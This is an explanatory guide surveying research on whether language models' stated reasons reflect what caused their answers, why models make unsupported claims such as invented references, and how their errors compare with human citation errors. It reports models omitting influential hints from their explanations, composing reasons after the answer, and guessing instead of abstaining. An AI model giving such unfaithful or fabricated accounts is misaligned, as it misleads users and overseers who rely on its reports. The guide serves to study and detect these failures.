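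Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. Wrong suggestions influenced answers on at most 5.9% of the trivia questions and 11.8% of the misconceptions. They influenced only 126 of Claude Opus 5.5's about 3,400 responses, so when the model answered "none" it was right roughly 97% of the time. But it would have been right almost as often by answering "none" every time. The models' accounts failed mostly in the few cases where a suggestion had influenced the answer, which is when a user needed them.

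A model can also acknowledge some kinds of information more reliably than others. When the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer, compared with 8% for users' suggestions. GPT-5 never credited the key, but the key influenced its answer in only eight cases.

### Training a model to give better accounts

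Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT, which uses the removal test to correct a model's accounts:

1. The model answers questions that come with a suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer, and ends with an account.
2. The researchers run the removal test on each piece of information.
3. They keep the model's reasoning and answer but replace the account with one that fits the test result.
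4. They train the model on the corrected responses.

Training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on users' suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, its accounts left out every influential suggestion. Afterwards, they left out 14% and wrongly credited 14% of the non-influential ones. When the researchers instead paired each training example with an account from another example chosen at random, the model scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the test results and not from practice at writing such accounts. On the questions used for the frontier models, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, higher than any of them.

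A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does nearly as well overall, and sometimes better. Its balanced accuracy is between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule can't separate the Monopoly case from the *Dallas* case. Among answers that match the suggestion, it always scores 0.50, while the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.77 on the main test questions.

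The method barely helped with notes in the system prompt (0.62 before, 0.63 after), and training on users' suggestions alone made accounts of search results worse. It also does not make a model less suggestible. The researchers tested it only on fairly small models, mostly with questions that have one short answer.

Wording the question more carefully does not replace the training or the removal test. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 when the researchers told it to name only information whose removal would have changed its answer.

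### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who added cues to their prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, or example questions in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written explanations didn't mention them.

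In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model's account is complete.

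Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined where models mention the misleading hints they follow. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed such a hint, words related to the hint occurred in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. In 11.8% they occurred in neither. For gpt-oss-120b, an extreme case, they occurred in the reasoning 93% of the time but in none of the 819 answers. Anyone checking a model's account should therefore search the reasoning, if it is available, for the information in question.

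Whether a factor is mentioned in a model's reasoning doesn't prove whether it influenced the answer. The study counted any occurrence of words such as "source" or "pattern", which can appear for other reasons. Some commercial products also don't show the reasoning at all.

Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning does not solve the problem for someone who reads only the answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the answer.

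### Reasons composed after the answer

Sometimes the reasoning seems to play little part in producing the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined when the answer becomes predictable in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They stopped at many points in the reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small program trained for this purpose, read the model's internal activity.
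- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read only the text so far.

On easier questions, which mainly require recall, the first two methods predicted the answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. The model kept generating apparent deliberation after its answer was already predictable. On hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the reasoning helped the model reach its answer. The methods matched closely for DeepSeek-R1 and less closely for gpt-oss-120b. Changes of mind in the text also appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they were not merely performative.

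Reasoning that comes after the answer can still be an accurate account, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out, but it is riskier when the answer is wrong. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) altered the internal activity of small models to push them from a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the models' explanations invented a premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others committed a fallacy, drawing a conclusion that did not follow from true premises. In both cases, the explanation supported an answer that something else had determined.

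A checker can look for such reasoning without access to a model's internals, even when the request contains nothing to remove. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again. In one such response, the reason given was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

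Among 15 leading models of the time and one untuned model, the share of question pairs with such a contradiction ranged from almost zero to 13%. The researchers believe that a leaning towards "yes" or "no" came first and the arguments followed. They accept that the contradictions could also arise because the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. Either way, someone who sees only one of the two answers cannot tell that the argument would have changed with the question.

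### When a reader needs the cause

A stated reason can be a good justification even if it did not cause the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person acting. This distinction is also useful for a model's answers. A proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is valid however the model found it, and a real study with a relevant finding supports a conclusion even if the model added the citation after reaching that conclusion.

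A reader who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true can therefore check the reasons with the methods for sources, facts and arguments, and ignore the model's account of how it reached the answer. What caused the answer matters when a reader wants to use it as a second opinion, as the user in the sample might.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give further examples of people who need to know how a model reached its answer. A doctor may need to know whether a model's diagnosis rested on medically relevant evidence. A developer who wants to fix an error has to find its cause. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the principal reasons, and a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not meet that requirement.

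The cause also matters for predicting what a model will do in other cases, and here models' explanations are of some use. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

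gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains were 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model that made the decision also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, so they seem to contain some information that the other models lack.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, so the stated principle cannot fully explain its choices. Changing a detail is a useful variant of the removal test when deleting the detail would leave a gap in the question.

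*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations made people more confident as well as better informed when they tried to predict its answers.

### Limits of the removal test

The test can miss duplicated information. If two documents in a request give the same wrong date, deleting only one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model would not have given that date without them. The checker then has to delete both together. At four repeats per document, testing ten documents one at a time takes 40 repeats, and testing combinations takes many more.

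A user can't delete a company's system prompt, and deleting an early message from a long conversation can make the later ones meaningless. Someone who has only a finished text from another person can't run the test, because it requires the original request and access to the same model. In these cases, the checker should mark the model's account as unverified.

Deciding whether two answers match can also be hard. Zhou and colleagues describe a question, taken from a song lyric, about what keeps falling on the singer's head. The user suggested "raindrops", and three of the four repeats gave "rain". The program that compared the answers did not count "rain" as a match, so it treated the suggestion as influential. The researchers' annotators questioned that judgment. Long answers cause this problem more often, so the checker should write down which conclusion to compare before reading the repeats.

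The test measures only whether an answer would have changed. If a document reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, the test will count the document as having no influence. The test can show whether the answer adds independent support, but not how the model produced it.

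## Why models make unsupported claims

A model's account of its own answer can be false, so asking it why it invented a reference explains little. Researchers have looked for causes in the training text, the tests developers use to compare models, and the activity inside models. The wording of a request probably matters too.

### Facts that appear only once in the training text

Models learn some of the falsehoods in their training text, so they may repeat popular misconceptions. A model can also produce a birthday that no document gives for that person, so learned falsehoods don't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

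In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They revised the argument for the journal Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares generating statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting them into valid statements and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the true training text, and half are errors picked at random.

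The argument turns a language model into a sorter and compares its mistakes in the two tasks:

1. Take a finite set of plausible statements, and let |V| be the number of valid ones and |E| the number of errors.
2. Sort a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.
3. Suppose the sorter accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorter's.
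4. Suppose the sorter rejects valid statements that make up a share r of the training text. This adds r/2 to the sorter's error rate. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold, taken together, about the same probability as the training text does, which is r. Hardly any of them are valid, because errors vastly outnumber valid statements, so the model spends nearly all of r on errors.

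Either way, the model's error rate is about twice the sorter's or more:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model is, in the sense of step 4. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its fit to the training text.

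For example, suppose the training text never mentions Kalai's birthday and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls below it. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the sorting task, so the sorter's error rate is 1/2. The formula then gives a generation error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

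The formula doesn't predict many spelling mistakes, because a sorter can learn to tell "greetings" from "greatings".

#### Estimating the number of errors

The birthday example shows what happens when a model has not seen a fact. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new.

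Suppose a tiny training text states Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local officials once each. Two of these ten statements occur only once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday belongs to someone new. Dividing by the four people instead of the ten statements would incorrectly give 50%.

For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

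error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). In the researchers' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

That figure leaves out the smaller terms. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is less than 8%, and with ten examples the formula guarantees nothing. The researchers also prove that a calibrated method can get its error rate down to about s, so the guarantee can't be made much stronger. They report that an experimental study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirmed the link between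 errors, calibration and facts that appear once.

The theorem predicts errors in details that nobody could work out from other information, such as dates, but few in facts that many documents repeat, such as the capitals of countries. The false biographies of Martin Monperrus, which give wrong dates and universities, fit this pattern.

#### What the theorem does not show

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, that questions come up in the same proportions as in that text, and that there is only one way to write each answer. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and the researchers expect even more errors as a result. The proof also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This is only roughly true of many facts about people. A first name, for example, can suggest the decade someone was born.

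Calibration is the most important assumption. The proof counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that abstained about every unfamiliar person would make none of these errors, but it would not be calibrated. If the training text usually states a date where the model abstains, the model gives "I don't know" far too much probability. That makes δ large, and the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

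Pretraining does not push a model away from the training text in this way, but post-training can. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they write that language models can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

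Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to have proved, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. The model in the proof can only output 1 for "stops" or 0 for "doesn't stop". Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program, so any such model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If the model could also output "I can't tell", it could leave the hard cases unanswered instead of getting them wrong.

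Another of their proofs takes any list of models and constructs a set of right answers that no model on the list fully matches. This shows that such a set exists, but not that real-world facts form one. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. No model can answer every possible question correctly, but a model can avoid false answers if it is allowed to leave some questions unanswered.

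#### Invented references are a harder case

Kalai and colleagues think the theorem does not explain invented references. Researchers publicise their work, so a title usually appears many times, for example on a personal web page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Few titles should therefore appear only once.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that unsupported claims may come from poor representation, meaning that the model stores the information in an unsuitable form. Its simplest example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Whether the sentence starts "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it gets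 at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on.

Modern models can also miscount letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models process tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly. Models may make similar errors with references, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

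If this is right, models should make some mistakes even in references to well-known papers. They did in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, but they made more mistakes with little-cited papers. How often a paper appears in the training text may therefore matter too.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they can end up favouring models that guess.

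The researchers examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a grader score each answer out of ten. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A partly invented answer can therefore score higher than an admission of not knowing.

#### When it pays to answer

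A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

Answering pays only if this is above 0, which means that c must be greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the tester therefore has to choose L so that L/(1 + L) equals t. The solution is

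L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 by mistake.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answered, so it should abstain. With a confidence of 0.8, it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Without a penalty, it should answer in both cases.

#### How the scoring changes the ranking

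SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compare the results of two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini ranks below o4-mini on accuracy, even though o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting only a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

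GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers told it to always make its best guess, it answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, increases of about 6 and 56 percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether scoring models on accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a simple fix. A model answered each question twice and compared the answers. If they were consistent, it gave the first, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score per question.

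| Model | No penalty, without the fix | No penalty, with the fix | Penalty of 1, without the fix | Penalty of 1, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The fix reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

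Changing the scoring is not enough by itself. When the researchers stated the scoring rules in the question and set the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero without the fix. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they must have answered many questions that they were too likely to get wrong.

These results show that scoring by accuracy favours guessing, but they don't show how many of today's false claims result from that incentive. Measuring this would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, whatever public leaderboards measure. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes such training choices itself.

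If scoring is an important cause of unsupported claims, models should tend to give exact answers where vague ones would be safer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "September 30" when it could say "Sometime in autumn". Exact detail in an answer is therefore not a sign that the model had a source. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing.

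### Familiar names that switch off "can't answer"

Models sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must separate questions they can answer from those they can't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke down the model's internal activity into "features", which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

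Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it answered that it could find no definite record of him. The researchers traced this answer to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names make these features more active.

When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

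The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activity directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

#### A false attribution traced to its cause

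The mechanism can fail when the model knows a person's name but not the fact requested. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that other people wrote. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their less famous co-authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

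Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to switch off the "can't answer" features, and the model then produced a plausible title.

This mechanism predicts that the risk of false claims is greatest for people whose names are familiar to the model but whose work it knows only in part. A completely unfamiliar name leaves "can't answer" switched on. The theorem about rare facts, taken alone, would instead predict the most false claims about the least-known people. The mechanism may also partly explain why invented references tend to name prominent researchers, although famous names are also more common in the training text.

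*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar signals for people and things such as athletes and films. Changing these signals made a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not know. The tool used to find the signals was trained on a model that had only been through pretraining, yet the signals also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

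The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku has limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and published successful cases. Some tests also contradicted their explanation. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes they made were large compared with the model's normal activity, so they concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

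### Abstention signals that come too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied what happens inside a model when a question has no answer. They tested ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used three sets of questions, each containing both answerable and unanswerable ones. In the first set, the unanswerable questions had no definite answer; in the second, they asked about passages that did not contain the answer; and in the third, they required several documents, one of which was missing.

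Before a model generates its first token, it computes a score for every token it could start with. The researchers divided the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and all others. They then defined a margin:

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering, and a negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

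In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about which questions they could not answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. This rate ranged from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

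#### What happens between the layers

A model processes its input in a series of layers, and the components in each layer add to the margin. The researchers identified the components that mattered most for the decision to answer or abstain, typically about 5% of the total. Those that push the model towards answering tend to be in earlier layers. Support for answering usually grew until about 80% of the way through the model, even when the model finally abstained. The components that push it towards abstaining mostly come later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier support for answering.

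The researchers compared the strength of the two groups of components by amplifying each group's output. Multiplying the answering components' output by ten almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. Even multiplying the abstaining components' output by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

Moderately amplifying the abstention signals reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the rate of abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models were therefore both too willing to answer and poor at telling the two kinds of question apart. A small program that read the important components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did, so the models contained more useful information than they used.

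Removing the answering components made models switch from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% compared with 3.4%). If those components only made models more likely to answer, removing them should have had the opposite effect. They also seem to help models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the work on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the small program improved decisions there too. These findings may still not hold for the largest models or for leading commercial models, which may work differently. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as the date of Kalai's birthday.

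The two studies also describe different starting points. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain by default unless a familiar name suppresses this, while in the ten smaller models the tendency to answer comes first. Both descriptions may be correct, because the studies used different models, questions and methods. In both, signals for answering compete with signals for abstaining, and the model can answer even when some of its internal activity favours abstaining.

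### Requests that leave a gap to fill

A model generates text that fits what came before. When a prompt asks for a quotation or five references, the model may therefore produce them even if it has no suitable ones to draw on.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and the model continued with "Pickleball". In the chat format, as described above, it declined to name a sport. The name was equally unfamiliar both times, but the unfinished sentence needed a sport to complete it.

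A language model can give a plausible answer that has no basis. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund whose initials did not match. All three were wrong, but each looked like a name that might be abbreviated.

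Berman and colleagues' test provides better evidence because it used two different requests with the same quotations. When asked who the author was, GPT-5.1 gave about twice as many right names as when asked only about the context, but it also gave about twice as many wrong ones.

Allowing models to leave a gap empty helps some much more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species of microbe and asked them to assign each species to a group, or answer "NA" if they did not know. The models still assigned a group in 33.6% of about 11,400 answers. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Many models therefore fill a gap even when they don't have to, but the experiment doesn't show how much the gap itself contributed, because it had no comparison request without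 one.

None of these tests varied how many quotations or references the user asked for. Researchers could do this by asking some models for "five references" and others for "any references you can confirm" on the same obscure subjects. If the explanation is right, the first request should produce more invented works, especially on subjects with fewer than five real ones.

Post-training may make models more likely to make unsupported claims. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes how training a model to be helpful also makes it tend to agree with users. A user who asks for five references implies that five exist, so a model that supplied only two would contradict the user.

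The style of a text can also call for details that the user didn't request. The user in the sample passage asked why dock workers had stopped wearing helmets, not for a paper or a quotation. But academic explanations of a theory usually name its author, give a date and quote a memorable line, so a model that imitates the style may supply all three. The details that a genre requires are therefore good ones for a reader to check first.

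### Hallucination, confabulation or indifference to truth

Researchers disagree about what to call this behaviour, partly because each name suggests a different cause. "Hallucination" is the most common name, but in people it means perceiving something that isn't there, which doesn't describe a model inventing someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues use the word but note that the human experience is fundamentally different.

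"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false details and believe them. It conveys the idea of filling a gap better than "hallucination" does. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge, so that its answers are arbitrary or contradict one another when the question is repeated. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave in answer to the same question are a clear example.

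A checker can test for the narrower sense by repeating the question and seeing whether the answer changes. But a stable answer may still be unsupported. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it every time, and three different models gave the same wrong year for Monperrus's doctorate.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They use "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way.

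Their description has an advantage over the other two because it covers lucky guesses as well as false statements. It also fits pretraining well, since pretraining rewards text that is likely to come next, whether or not it is true.

The description of models as indifferent to truth fits less well after post-training. A test that gives a point for each right answer rewards truth, although it scores a false answer no lower than an abstention. The internal signals are also hard to reconcile with complete indifference. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline when it did not recognise a name, and the ten smaller models were less inclined to answer unanswerable questions. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a model can have a signal that affects its output without caring about the truth. Experiments on features and margins cannot settle that, because it depends on whether a model can care about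 anything.

The term "unsupported claim" applies to any statement without adequate grounds, so a checker can use it without knowing what, if anything, the model was trying to do.

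## How model errors differ from human errors

People cited imaginary sources, misreported studies and reasoned badly long before language models existed. To see what is new about model errors, we have to compare each kind, such as false attributions or bad inferences, with the same kind of human error.

### How people get attributions wrong

People often remember a claim but not where it came from. Psychologists call the mental processes of judging a memory's origin "source monitoring". *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for studying these judgements and how they fail. One failure is cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own. Another is remembering fiction as fact. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of telling a joke to the person who told it to you.

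Source confusion is probably also one reason people misattribute sayings to famous figures. Someone who remembers "survival of the fittest" but not its author is likely to guess Charles Darwin, the best-known name that fits, and others then copy the guess.

#### How often people misreport what they cite

The best human baseline comes from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 cited claims with their sources. Most of these claims, which they call "quotations", are in the citing author's own words.

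An estimated 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way. About half of these were major errors (8.0% of all claims), which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one, an author stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Another 7.8% of all claims had minor errors. In one of these, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became "42 patients".

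The rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), by the same researchers, reported a higher estimate of 25.4% because many of the studies it covered recorded the number of references checked, not the number of claims. Authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors per 100 references amount to about 16 per 100 claims. When the researchers recalculated the older estimate per claim, it fell to 17.0%.

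Error rates vary widely between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Articles in prestigious journals were only slightly more accurate. Baethge and Jergas mention innocent causes, including time pressure, misreading, and revisions that change a sentence but not its reference. The claims date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can have caused almost none of these errors.

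These figures are not fairly comparable with those from the *OpenBioRQ* audit of AI research agents, because the agents were answering unsolved questions, for which a fully supporting source may not exist. The two judges' rates for wrong papers in that audit were 10.6% and 15.9%, not far above the 8.0% for people, but partial support was far more common than minor errors are among people. A fair comparison would have people and models write about the same questions, and would hide from the raters who wrote what.

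#### A phantom paper that people made

Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers decades ago that the sources cited in medical articles are "occasionally even imaginary" (quoted in Mogull, 2017, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*).

A well-documented example concerns Gerard Salton, a pioneer of the methods behind search engines. Many authors credit him with the vector space model, which represents documents and search queries as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. Some cite a 1975 overview called "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", but Dubin (2004) shows in *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* that no such paper exists.

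Salton published two related articles in 1975, and Dubin concludes that the phantom is usually a confusion of the two. One was Salton, Wong and Yang's *A vector space model for automatic indexing*, which is about choosing the words that best distinguish documents. Salton's first full description of the vector space model as a way of retrieving documents came in a 1989 book. Authors assumed he had published such a description around 1975, and the real article's title was close to what they expected.

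Even some of Salton's colleagues cited the nonexistent paper, as did a few of the last articles that list Salton as a co-author, which appeared around the time of his death in 1995. A record on the reference website BibBase still lists it as Salton, Wong and Yang (1975), *A vector space model for information retrieval*, with a volume, an issue and page numbers.

That record has the same authors, journal, year and issue as the real article, and only the title is wrong. Under the two-details rule for nonexistent works, it would count as a real work with a corrupted reference. But correcting the title would not fix the citation, because the real article is not the overview that the citing authors describe. A checker would also have to apply the support test.

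Opening the article would have exposed the mistake, which suggests that many authors copied the reference without reading the article. Others may have read it and misremembered its title. The blog post *Citation delusions* describes how its writer, then a doctoral student who liked to see papers before citing them, looked for Salton's and found Dubin's article instead.

#### What is different in models

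The Salton phantom grew out of real articles, and most of the human errors in the medical studies began with a real source that somebody misread, misremembered or didn't open. A model can produce a reference that isn't based on any real source and still fill in every detail. A person who can't remember a volume number has to look it up, leave it out or knowingly make one up, but a model can generate an invented number in the same few tokens as a real one. A complete reference used to be modest evidence that somebody had seen the article or copied from someone who had, but it is now much weaker evidence of this.

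A model that answers without retrieval also has no memory of having read anything. When source monitoring fails, a person assigns a memory to the wrong occasion, but the real occasion may have left a trace, such as a note, a library loan or a colleague who recommended the book. Pretraining keeps no usable record of which documents a claim came from, so if a user asks for the source, the model generates another attribution. Retrieval partly changes this, because the documents are in the conversation and a checker can open them.

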